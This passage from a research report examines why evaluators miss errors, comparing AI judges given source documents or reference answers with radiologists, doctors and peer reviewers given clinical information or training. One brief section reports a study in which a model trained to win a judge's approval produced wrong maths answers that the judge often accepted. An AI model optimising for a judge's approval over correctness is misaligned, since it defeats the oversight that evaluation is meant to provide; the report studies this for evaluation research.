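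Judges could get credit under the strict rule by quoting much of the answer. In a related test, judges without the source flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers. A judge that quotes three quarters of an answer will usually include the faulty part, whatever its reason for objecting.

The researchers therefore preferred a rule in which a small language model decided whether each complaint identified the marked error. This rule is more generous because a complaint can count without an exact quotation, but it is stricter about what the complaint means. Under this rule, the judge scored 65% without the source and 91% with it. It found 173 errors only with the source and 25 only without it.

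Whether the source seems to help depends on the choice of rule, so the matching model needs checking too. When the researchers paired complaints with errors from unrelated answers, the matching model wrongly accepted only 3 of 300 pairs. A second model agreed with at least 92% of its decisions on RAGTruth. But no person checked any of the matching model's decisions, and the two rules disagreed more often about complaints made without the source, which could exaggerate the source's benefit.

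Two other comparisons avoid this matching step. In one, the judges only had to give a verdict on each of the 1,100 claims. The other uses RAGTruth's own scoring method, which compares the characters a judge flagged with the marked ones and so penalises quoting too much. By that method, the most expensive judge scored 0.217 without the source, while the cheapest scored 0.336 with it.

### How the advance predictions turned out

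Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs. They tested 81, and 32 met the numerical target while 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm the dates.

The researchers' predictions about judges with and without the source mostly held, but their predictions about the controls were much less accurate. They expected the wrong document to leave the hit rate almost unchanged, but it rose by 15 points. They expected ten irrelevant documents to remove at least half of the source's benefit, but about 85% of it remained. They expected removing the most relevant sentences to lower the hit rate by at least 15 points, but it fell by fewer than 6. The explanations for these results were developed after the results were known, so they deserve less confidence than the main comparison.

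### Reference answers and what the judge already knows

A source document gives the judge material to check the work against, while a *reference answer* gives it a solution to the same question. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied references mainly for questions about business and finance, such as how to account for a lease. A capable judge could work out these answers unaided, so a reference can fill a real gap in background knowledge.

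The researchers had five models answer the questions, then had them judge other answers. They measured agreement with human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Questions it could answer: without → with a human-written reference | Questions it could not answer: without → with a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
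| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.65 |

Every judge benefited much more from a reference answer on questions it couldn't answer itself. This is better evidence of a knowledge gap than recovery alone, because the researchers had tested each judge's ability separately. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference did not help it on these questions (0.13), so having an answer to compare with was not enough.

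The judges' failures may not have come from a lack of knowledge, however. Many of the questions required calculations, and the human references included the full reasoning as well as the result. A judge that had the necessary accounting knowledge but misapplied it would also have failed without the reference and improved with it. An experimenter could separate these two explanations by supplying only the relevant accounting rule.

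References also helped on questions that the judges could answer, though less. These judges presumably had the knowledge and didn't always use it.

### Wrong references and correct ones that mislead

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with one from an unrelated question, a difference well within the margin of error. It was 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had confirmed was correct, and 0.69 with a human-written one. Evidently, whether the reference is correct matters more than who wrote it.

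The remaining advantage of the human-written references may be partly an artefact. The experts who labelled the answers saw those same references and had instructions to grade as if the references were correct, so a judge given the same text would agree with the experts more.

With a wrong reference, agreement fell to 0.21. People had edited the correct references to change the final answer while keeping the style, and the judges then rejected many correct answers. Occasionally a judge noticed the mistake and overruled the reference. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, judges overruled wrong references much more often, perhaps because many of the references were absurd. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions dropped 49 points with randomly chosen references, but only 22 points with plausible wrong ones. Plausible false facts may therefore mislead judges most easily.

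Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references for 40 maths and reasoning questions in a popular benchmark and found that 15 had wrong answers or faulty reasoning.

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when a question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a human-written summary of each news article to help it check another summary. The judge's balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with the article alone to 0.618 with the reference summary added, and the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. The judge probably treated true details as errors because the reference had left them out.

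On questions with a single correct answer, judging was more accurate with the reference answer than with the source material (balanced accuracy of 0.919 versus 0.852). Part of this advantage is trivial, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

### Judges without a reference

Some judges miss errors in problems that they can solve. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model judged wrong answers to school maths problems. The answers came from a model that had been training to win the judge's approval. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The problems and answers were the same in both cases and the judge received no new facts, so in the first case it had failed to use knowledge it already had.

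Committing to a solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In a similar test on code, it helped the larger judges but not the smallest one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) also tests what a judge knows about a task before varying whether it gets a reference and where in the prompt the reference appears. Testing knowledge first helps distinguish judges that need the reference from those that only need to use what they know.

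A judge's own beliefs can also distort its verdicts. Kumar and colleagues found that their judge was better at spotting false answers when it saw the answer without the question, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. With the question, it flagged 54% of correct answers, compared with 20% without it. They suggest that the question led the judge to guess an answer and mark down anything different. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

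### What does not carry over to people

The size of these effects is a poor guide to how human evaluators would respond. Kumar and colleagues' judges usually knew they were looking for errors and often had a list of the kinds to look for, so they already had part of the help that a warning or a checklist gives a person. Many of the programmers in the code review experiments had no such prompt, so a supplied fact would also have reminded them to think about security.

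People who lack the facts they need also tend to fail differently from AI judges. The judges often objected to most of the text, whereas most of the uninstructed programmers approved the MD5 code without mentioning the flaw. A source often helped the judges mainly by stopping them from making unfounded objections, but it would have to help a person who raises no objections mainly by letting them find more errors.

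Ten irrelevant documents barely affected the AI judge, but a human rater paid by the task might skim them all or give up. A person who had only the answer about the second floor could also ask to see the passages, which the judge in the experiment could not do.

AI judges are convenient because they have no memory of earlier runs, but this also limits what they can show about people. A person who has already given a verdict might defend it, or become suspicious because someone has come back with another fact, and a fresh run can't reveal either effect. Researchers studying how people respond to information that arrives after a verdict have to test people.

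## Image readers told the patient's history before or after reading

Researchers have tested radiologists in this way since the 1960s. A radiologist searches an image for signs of injury or disease, usually with a note from the referring doctor about the patient's symptoms and history. An experimenter can withhold the note or show it before or after the radiologist reads the image.

The history is a fact about the patient, so a radiologist rarely learns from it what a disease looks like, but it can help in other ways. A radiologist who reads "pain at the base of the little toe" knows where to look. If the history is "fever and cough", the radiologist knows what to look for, and an abnormality is more likely to be present. The history is also evidence about what a finding means, because a faint shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia in a child with a fever than in a healthy one.

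A radiologist without the patient's history is a little like the code reviewer without the specification, but a broken toe may be visible on the X-ray even if the radiologist doesn't know where it hurts. If telling radiologists where it hurts is enough for them to find the fracture, they already knew what a fracture looks like.

*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies. Sixteen measured accuracy, and most of these found that knowing the patient's history improved it. The studies are not very strong, though. Their median quality score was 4 out of 9, only one had a control group, and none had more than 11 readers. In most of them the same people read the same images twice, so they may have remembered some. Many of the X-ray studies are more than thirty years old, so their effect sizes may not carry over to modern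 equipment.

An earlier review, Loy and Irwig's *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (2004), covered 16 comparisons and found none in which the history significantly reduced accuracy. The benefit was smaller in the ten studies with real histories than in the six with histories invented by the researchers. One possible reason is that a researcher who invents a history probably knows what the film shows and may give it away in the history, whereas a referring doctor doesn't yet know.

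### The same history, early or late

The most useful experiment for separating these effects is a 1994 study by Berbaum and colleagues, which Castillo and colleagues summarise. Nine readers read 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children three times, four months apart. They got the patient's history before viewing the X-ray, after viewing it, or not at all.

The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal film as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

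| When the readers got the history | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.675 |
| After viewing the film | 0.693 |
| Before viewing the film | 0.745 |

Readers did significantly better when they were told the history before reading than when they were told it after, and being told after was not significantly better than not being told at all. In the raw figures, readers told after gained about a quarter as much as those told before.

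The history contained the same facts in both cases, so its content alone can't explain the difference. Castillo and colleagues do not say whether the film was still on display when the late history arrived. If it was gone, the readers could only reconsider what they remembered and could not find a shadow they had missed, so the early history would have helped mainly by guiding their search. If the film was still there, they could have searched again, but either didn't or stuck to their first impression. Either way, the history seems to have helped mostly while the readers were forming their view of the film.

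In a before-and-after test, a fact supplied after the verdict may fail to restore detection because it came too late to guide the search, even though it would have prevented the miss if the evaluator had known it from the start. The programmers who got a warning after their first code review had the code in front of them again, and many found the flaw. The rater of the fever answer should likewise have to reread the answer after learning the limit for paracetamol, not just reconsider the score.

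The late readings also help with a problem in the simpler studies. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) points out that a reading with the history can be more accurate simply because the history is itself evidence, even if the reader interprets the image no better. In its breast ultrasound example, doctors who could see the patient's mammogram scored 4.6% higher on the ultrasound than doctors who couldn't. But a clinic has the mammogram anyway and can combine it with the ultrasound reading afterwards. When the analysis combined the mammogram with both kinds of reading, the difference became much smaller.

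In the experiment with children's films, the history was equally good evidence whether readers received it before or after reading, but it added 0.070 when given before and only 0.018 when given after. So its value as evidence probably explains little of the 0.070, unless readers ignored the late history because they had already made up their minds.

There is some direct evidence that earlier information can change what an expert sees. In *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, Schill, Gray and Brady (2023) showed 34 radiologists mammograms for three seconds each and asked whether the abnormality was a mass or a calcification (a deposit of calcium). Each mammogram appeared at five levels of visual noise, mixed in with others. On the noisiest versions, accuracy was 0.60 when the radiologists had started with the clear versions and 0.55 when they had started with the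 noisy ones. The gain was small, the task was nearly impossible, and a clear image gives a radiologist far more information than a line of text. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a patient's history helps more when the reader gets it before looking at the image.

### Where it hurts

Most patients in accident departments can say where it hurts, which tells the person reading their X-rays where to look. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992), in *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs*, had two emergency doctors and five radiologists read 50 sets of X-rays, 30 with subtle fractures and 20 without. The readers got the history and the exact site of the symptoms for half the sets, and at most a rough description such as "injured hand" for the other half. Six months later they read all the sets again with the halves swapped, so a second look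 can't explain the result.

Correct diagnoses rose from 72.3% to 80.3% overall, and from 68.1% to 81.4% on the films with fractures. The seven readers got 28 more of their 350 readings right, and the whole gain came from the 210 readings of films with fractures. The score on films without fractures stayed at 110 out of 140, so the readers raised no more false alarms than before. By the formula for separate groups, the extra information prevented about 42% of the misses.

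Some of this may have come from the rest of the history. An experiment by Sarwar and colleagues (2014), also in Castillo's review, comes closer to testing a pointer alone. Seven readers examined 226 foot X-rays with a written history, and on another occasion with a drawing that marked where the foot hurt. They found 73% of the fractures with the drawing and 67% without it, so the drawing prevented about 18% of the misses. They correctly cleared 94% of the unbroken feet with the drawing and 93% without it. They also took 50 seconds per case instead of 53, as expected if the drawing shortened the search.

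The site of pain shows readers where to look, but it is also some evidence of a fracture, because a painful bone is more likely to be broken than a painless one. If the films without fractures came from patients who had hurt a foot without breaking it, they had a painful spot too, so marking it mainly told readers where a fracture would be if there was one. The steady false-alarm rates in both experiments fit this explanation. The readers who then found fractures they had missed must have known what a fracture looks like, and had either not examined the right bone closely or seen the fracture and dismissed it.

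Telling readers where to look doesn't always help. Von Kummer and colleagues (1996) had six readers look for early stroke damage on 45 brain scans, first without knowing which side of the patient's body was weak and then knowing it. Stroke damage usually weakens the opposite side of the body, so the readers then knew which half of the brain to search, but this made no significant difference. They already knew that the scans came from stroke patients, and half a brain is still a large area to search for a faint change. They also reread the scans after only 30 minutes, when they could probably remember some of their first answers.

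### False alarms in the suspected place

Telling readers where to look can also change where false alarms occur without changing their total. In *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016) asked 12 radiologists to look for lesions on 40 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The first time, the radiologists were told only that the patients had been coughing for at least three weeks. Two weeks later they saw the same images, without realising it. This time they were told that every patient had turned out to have a lung tumour six months after a "normal" report, and which lobe the tumour was in.

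With this information, the radiologists located more of the lesions. They also raised more false alarms inside the named lobe and fewer outside it. Scored by whole images, neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate changed significantly. An experimenter who recorded only "abnormal" or "normal" would have missed both the benefit and the harm. (If each of the five lobes is equally likely, naming one gives away about 2.3 bits.)

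The second reading was meant to resemble the work of an expert witness. When a patient's family sues over a missed tumour, another radiologist examines the old film, knowing that there was a tumour and usually where it was. Schill and colleagues cite a study in which 82% of cases that two or three physicians had called normal later turned out to contain tumours "visible in retrospect". Readers detected those tumours knowing that they were there and where to look, so a court can't infer from the result whether a competent radiologist would have seen them without that help. The result certainly doesn't show that the first radiologist lacked knowledge.

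### Signs of disease on normal films

A history that names a disease can lead readers to see signs of it that aren't there. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993), in *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, gave radiologists chest X-rays of children with a history of either "bronchiolitis", an infection of the small airways, or "well child". The researchers gave the wrong history for half of the films that were hard to classify.

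The radiologists reported more signs of bronchiolitis on normal films when these were labelled "bronchiolitis". These films served the same purpose as a clean twin. The history made no significant difference to the number of signs they reported on the hard-to-classify films of children who did have the disease. In this experiment, the suggestive history caused false alarms without clearly improving detection.

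Doubilet and Herman (1981) found a large gain and the same kind of harm. Readers detected 38% of the subtle abnormalities on a set of chest X-rays when the history was unrelated to them, and 84% when it suggested them. But the history had also suggested all nine false alarms. The experiment tested eight abnormalities across only seven cases, so the size of the gain is not a reliable guide to everyday practice.

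Real histories are sometimes wrong, and a wrong history can make a report less accurate. In a study by Leslie and colleagues (2000), three radiologists shared 50 CT scans, producing two reports per scan. They wrote each report knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, then reconsidered it after seeing the original request. Nineteen of the 100 reports changed, mostly for the better. But in three of the five cases where the request contained incorrect information, the report became less accurate, though five cases are too few for a reliable rate. *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, an experiment on mammograms, likewise concludes that earlier diagnostic information can override what is visible in the image.

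In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (1986), correct suggestions improved detection, while plausible but wrong ones led to very few false alarms. Castillo and colleagues excluded this experiment from their review because of its quality, so it is weak evidence against the other studies. The choice of films may also explain part of the disagreement, since Babcook and colleagues deliberately included ambiguous ones, where expectations can influence the reading most.

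### Expecting more disease

An experimenter can also raise readers' expectations without saying what to look for or where. In Littlefair's *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, radiologists correctly judged fewer of the normal chest images to be normal when the context was cancer than when it was a visa application. The conditions did not differ significantly in any other way, so being readier to report abnormalities brought no measurable gain in detection.

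In another experiment, researchers told 22 radiologists to expect different numbers of lesions on the same 15 abnormal chest X-rays. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the radiologists' eyes moved significantly more when they expected more lesions, but that they were no more accurate.

A warning seems to have helped the code reviewers more, probably because it reminded them to think about security, whereas a radiologist always knows to look for abnormalities.

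Radiologists can overlook things outside the task they have in mind. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* describes an experiment where 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and the last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. Twenty of them missed it, though most of those had looked straight at it. They all knew what a gorilla looks like, but they had no reason to look for anything other than a nodule. Pointing them to that part of the scan would have added little, since most had already looked there.

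A direct question can supply such a reason. In a study of neck scans by Aubin and colleagues (2010), none of the six radiologists described the vertebral arteries, which run up through the neck to the brain, until the request asked about them, and then all six did. Cohen and Ellett (2012) found that reports on children's X-rays gave the position of a feeding tube in 134 of 141 cases when the doctor had asked about it, but in only 4 of 13 when the doctor hadn't. Some of these radiologists had probably seen the arteries or the tube and considered them not worth mentioning, so an omission from a report doesn't always mean that the reader missed something on the image. The request about the arteries also defined the anomaly in question, so it may have taught some of the readers a fact they didn't know.

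### Histories that made no difference

Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) had five readers interpret 247 chest X-rays with and without the patient's history, and found no significant difference for any disease they tested, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. The readers took about 6.5 seconds longer per case with the history. This was one of the larger sets of images in Castillo's review, so the result deserves some weight.

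The kind of history may explain this. Castillo and colleagues describe the history used here as general, whereas the fracture studies gave readers an exact location. The type of abnormality may matter too. In a 1988 study of chest X-rays by Berbaum and colleagues, a tentative diagnosis helped readers find complex lesions but not simple nodules. Mentioning a nodule would not help a reader who already looks for nodules on every chest X-ray.

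A more recent study of cancer patients, *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, also found little change in overall accuracy (85% to 86%). The three readers detected 60% of metastases, up from 48%, but with so few cases the increase could easily be chance. Nearly all of the increase came from the least experienced reader, who went from 31% to 63%, while the most experienced stayed at 56%.

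A patient's history doesn't explain what a metastasis looks like, so the difference, if it is real, probably doesn't reflect a knowledge gap in the least experienced reader. More likely, experienced readers search well without help and a beginner needs to know what to search for. The least experienced reader also raised more false alarms with the history, clearing 87% of the unaffected cases instead of 91%.

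### When two readers agree more

Some studies measure agreement between readers rather than accuracy. In *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography* (Zontul, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), two rheumatologists graded X-rays of the joints between the spine and the pelvis in 64 patients with spondyloarthritis, a group of inflammatory diseases that can damage these joints. Three months later they graded the same X-rays again, this time with a sheet giving each patient's age, symptoms, date of diagnosis and blood results.

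The two readers now agreed on whether the X-ray showed definite disease in 92% of patients, up from 77%. Both saw definite disease in 17 patients, down from 26, and neither did in 42, up from 23. So the extra information made them report less disease, the opposite of the "bronchiolitis" label's effect. Zontul and colleagues suggest that without the clinical details, the readers had graded doubtful joints too high for fear of missing something.

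We can't tell from agreement whether the two readers became more accurate, because readers who rely on the same sheet will agree more even if they pay less attention to the X-ray. A radiologist had already checked the patients' joints on MRI scans, and those findings would have been a good standard to compare the grades with. In the study of cancer patients, agreement instead fell from 0.41 to 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

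The informed reading also came second for every patient, so some of the change may be due to practice. Song, Song and colleagues used the same order with 109 patients' X-rays in *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation*. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.84, but no group read the films twice without the history, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the history. Rickett and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the halves.

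### Reading the film first

After a study of mammograms, researchers quoted by the University of Washington (1996) recommended that radiologists examine the film and form a preliminary conclusion before reading the patient's history. They expected this to reduce unnecessary tests on women without cancer whose history sounds alarming. They still wanted radiologists to read the history afterwards, particularly for a patient with a lump, because it helps them decide which additional views to take.

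The experiment with children's films suggests that this order has a drawback, since a late history did little to improve detection. The recommendation makes more sense where false alarms are the main worry than where a miss is worse. A radiologist might get the benefits of both orders by writing down a first impression, reading the history and then searching the whole film again. Berbaum's experiment doesn't show whether this would work, because the readers may not have had the film to search a second time.

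## Teaching the knowledge earlier, or testing it after the miss

A fact supplied with the work, like a patient's history attached to an X-ray, usually gives evaluators a hint about where to look. An experimenter can avoid this by teaching them the relevant knowledge earlier, on other cases, and checking whether they then miss fewer errors. The experimenter can also supply nothing and, after evaluators miss an error, test whether they had the knowledge to find it.

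### Doctors who studied look-alike diseases

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, taught 91 second-year internal medicine residents in Brazil to tell similar diseases apart. They wanted to know whether such knowledge protects doctors from *availability bias*, the tendency to settle on whatever diagnosis comes to mind most easily, for instance because the last patient had it.

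1. Each resident spent two hours on written cases, either of diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or of diseases that cause jaundice. They gave a diagnosis, listed the findings for and against it and its rivals, and picked out the features that distinguish the diseases. They then compared their lists with those of four experts and underlined the features they had overlooked.
2. A week later, the residents judged how likely a suggested diagnosis was in each of five cases. One of these was a case of inflammatory bowel disease for some residents and of viral hepatitis for the others.
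3. In what the researchers presented as a separate study, everyone then diagnosed six new cases. Three looked like inflammatory bowel disease and three looked like hepatitis, but all six patients had something else.

Residents who had just read about hepatitis were primed to diagnose it in the three jaundice cases. On these misleading cases, residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and those who had studied the other group of diseases scored 0.24. By the formula for separate groups, studying the relevant diseases prevented about a fifth of the lost marks.

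On the three cases without a misleading predecessor, the scores did not differ significantly. These figures are easy to misread, because every resident had studied one of the two groups of diseases. The residents whom the paper calls "non-immunised" had studied the diseases in the cases where nothing misled them. Rearranged by what each resident had studied, the scores are:

| Cases | Resident had studied these diseases | Resident had studied the others |
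|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Not misleading | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Studying raised scores by 16 points on the misleading cases and 5 on the rest. This suggests that the residents already knew most of the distinguishing features, and studying mainly helped them notice those features when they had a wrong diagnosis in mind. If they had learned many new facts, they should have improved more on the other cases.

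The evidence for this reading is weak, though. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 8 points worse to 17 points better, so it includes a gain as large as the one on the misleading cases. The difference between the two gains is not significant either. (The paper's comparison of its two groups over all six cases amounts to a test of this difference, and gives p = 0.17.)

### Little leakage, but two possible benefits

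The residents had studied features of several diseases a week before they saw the test cases. Nothing in the test indicated which feature mattered in a particular case, or that the obvious diagnosis was wrong. At most, they may have noticed that diarrhoea or jaundice had come up again. The lesson barely changed the probability a resident would assign to the decisive finding before reading the case, so the location leak, as defined for the fever answer, was close to zero bits.

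The drawback is that studying cases can train attention as well as supply facts. The exercise made residents look for evidence against their first idea, a habit that is useful for any disease. That habit can't explain the 16-point difference between the groups, because both practised it.

But residents may also have learned to look for specific features they already knew about. Suppose a resident knew that antibiotics can cause bowel inflammation, but overlooked a course of antibiotics in a practice case. After underlining it in the experts' list, the resident might check every patient's history for antibiotics. The exercise would then have helped the resident use existing knowledge, even though it would look as if it had taught new medical knowledge.

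Mamede and colleagues conclude that susceptibility to this bias comes mainly from a lack of knowledge. Their definition of knowledge includes how firmly a doctor has stored a feature in memory, so they count a feature that the doctor knows but tends to overlook as weak knowledge. This report would count it as unused knowledge, and the experiment is consistent with either description.

They contrast their lesson with courses that teach doctors about biases in general, which made doctors more aware of bias but did not reduce their errors. Reminders have worked better when doctors got them during the diagnosis, much as the warning helped code reviewers who then went straight back to the code.

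### Short training for journal reviewers

Training reviewers of scientific papers has had smaller effects. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors.

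Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained ones, so training prevented about 9% of the misses. ASAPbio notes that the benefit was no longer apparent after six months. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, but all three papers were full of errors, so we can't tell whether trained reviewers would also have been harsher on a sound paper.

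A small gain could mean that the reviewers already knew what the course taught, or that they didn't learn it. The first explanation is plausible for at least one of the errors, biased randomisation. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed this error, but fewer than 40% of the others had. It is hard to believe that so many reviewers of medical trials had never heard that randomisation should be unbiased. To find out which explanation is right for the other errors, an experimenter would need to test the reviewers' knowledge at the end of the course.

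Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, did record how well people learned. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After an online course, each checked one manuscript using a tool with questions on eight things a trial report should include and on whether the main outcome had changed since the trial was registered. Pairs of experts checked the same manuscripts to establish what was missing.

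The novices flagged 86% of the incomplete items, whereas the journals' own reviewers had mentioned only 20%. But this is weak evidence about who knew more, because the tool prompted the novices about every item, while nobody had specifically asked the journals' reviewers to check any of them. An experienced reviewer who didn't mention a missing detail may have been thinking about the statistics or considered the detail unimportant. The novices also had the tool in front of them as they worked, so they got prompts during the review as well as a lesson beforehand.

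The novices raised more false alarms, too. They flagged 39% of the items that were complete, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers. How well they told complete items from incomplete ones varied a lot:

| Item | Correct answers during the course | Incomplete items flagged | Complete items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 100% | 89% | 5% |
| Blinding | 45% | 57% | 24% |
| Number of participants at each stage | 32% | 92% | 79% |
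| Harms from the treatment | 41% | 97% | 92% |

The novices had their highest hit rate on harms, but they objected to nearly every manuscript's account of harms, whether or not anything was missing. They had also answered most of the practice questions on this topic incorrectly. They did far better on trial registration, which all of them had mastered during the course. Blinding fits this pattern less well, but the practice scores still help distinguish hits that reflected knowledge from those that came from flagging everything.

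### A knowledge test before the answers

In a companion experiment, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) measured what the doctors knew instead of teaching them. Sixty-two residents at a hospital in Rotterdam first judged suggested diagnoses for a few cases, then diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled diseases the residents had just read about but had a different diagnosis.

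The residents then took a speeded test. For each disease, they saw 24 findings one at a time and had at most two seconds to decide whether each one was associated with the disease. Half of them were. The researchers scored only the findings that distinguish the disease from its look-alikes, and divided the residents into a stronger and a weaker half.

On the four misleading cases, residents in the weaker half gave the misleading diagnosis 0.97 times on average, and those in the stronger half 0.35 times. On the other four cases, the two halves made this kind of mistake about equally often (0.61 and 0.52 times). Both halves spent about 80 seconds on each misleading case, so the stronger residents did not avoid the mistake by taking longer.

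The researchers didn't control which residents knew more, so the stronger residents may have been better doctors in other ways, although the two halves had similar clinical experience. The Brazilian experiment reduces this concern because its participants were randomly assigned which diseases to study.

With a two-second limit, a resident who would have recognised a finding after ten seconds counts as not knowing it. The same resident would pass an untimed test, and a missed diagnosis would then look like a failure to use something they knew. The two-second limit may be better for predicting who will notice a feature during a diagnosis, but it is too strict for deciding whether someone has never learned a fact.

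The published scores are also averages over all the diseases. They show that people who know more make fewer of these mistakes, but not whether a particular resident who missed coeliac disease lacked the facts about it. An experimenter could find that out by comparing each miss with that resident's answers about the disease.

### Knowing the fact and accepting the false premise

Knowing the relevant fact hardly protects people from the *Moses illusion*, named after the trick question about Moses and the ark. In the experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach, participants had an error rate of 52% on distorted questions when they could supply the fact, and 54% on all distorted questions. They could supply about 73% of the facts. These figures imply an error rate of roughly 60% when they couldn't supply the fact, only about 8 points higher than when they could.

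Psychologists call this *knowledge neglect*, as Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) explains. More motivation does little to prevent it. In another of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, participants could win up to 12 euros for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones, but they accepted only 16% fewer false premises. A warning isn't enough either. In the original study, according to The Conversation, 80% of participants missed the wrong name in the question about Moses, even though the researchers had told them that some questions would contain mistakes and shown them an example.

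In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 100 people each question twice. Participants first had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, then saw the question again with no time limit. They caught 20.4% of the false premises the first time and 35.9% the second time, so they corrected about a fifth of their misses without being given any new facts. On similar questions with a true premise, they answered 92% correctly in the second round, so they must have known most of the facts they were failing to use.

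The usual explanation is that people check only whether a sentence roughly matches what they remember. Moses and Noah are both biblical leaders, so the question seems familiar. When researchers replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. A reviewer may miss the problem with the MD5 code for the same reason. They would object at once to passwords in plain text, but MD5 is a hash function, which is what they expect to see there.

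Experts are less prone to the illusion in their own field, but *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) concludes that even very familiar knowledge does not always come to mind when needed. A high score on a knowledge test is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator will catch errors in the facts it covers.

### Hindsight in a later knowledge test

A knowledge test is much less useful after the experimenter has revealed the error. Suppose 100 reviewers missed the MD5 error, and 40 of them had never heard that MD5 was unsafe. The experimenter explains the error and then asks all 100 whether MD5 is fit for passwords. Nearly everyone will say no, including the 40 who learned it a minute ago, and the experimenter will conclude that nearly all of them already knew MD5 was unsafe when they missed the error.

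Asking the reviewers what they knew before the explanation only partly solves this. Once a fact seems obvious, it is hard to remember not having known it, so some of the 40 may sincerely but wrongly report that they knew it. Others may claim not to have known it, since ignorance is a better excuse than carelessness. The code reviewers who explained their misses after seeing the answer had the same problem, as do radiologists who look back at a tumour that a colleague missed.

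Investigators of past errors also struggle to tell a knowledge gap from faulty reasoning. Mamede and colleagues cite a review of 100 diagnostic errors in hospitals that attributed only about 3% to a lack of knowledge and the vast majority to faulty reasoning. They object that such a review can establish what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning, but not why. A doctor who gives too much weight to a misleading blood result may have been careless, or may never have learned that another disease can cause the same result. A reviewer who already knows the diagnosis would see either as faulty reasoning.

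The Rotterdam residents took their knowledge test after the diagnoses but before they saw the answers, which avoids the problem. A test before the work would avoid it too, but would remind evaluators of the facts they were about to need. But diagnosing the cases first may also have brought some facts to mind and improved the residents' test scores.

Exposure to an error can also make people do worse on a later test. Beucler and colleagues, citing *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010), point out that people are less accurate on the facts after answering distorted questions about them. Someone who has just read about Moses and the ark may name Moses when asked who built it, and be counted as lacking a fact they knew before reading. An experimenter can estimate this effect by giving the same knowledge test to similar people who have not seen the flawed work.

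For the password function, the test might mix questions about other parts of the code with one asking which of six hash functions are suitable for storing passwords. A single question about MD5 would reveal the error to a reviewer who had just approved the function.

### When a wrong answer distorts the check

People's own mistakes can distort a later test even when nobody tells them they were wrong. The best evidence comes from a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people say 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

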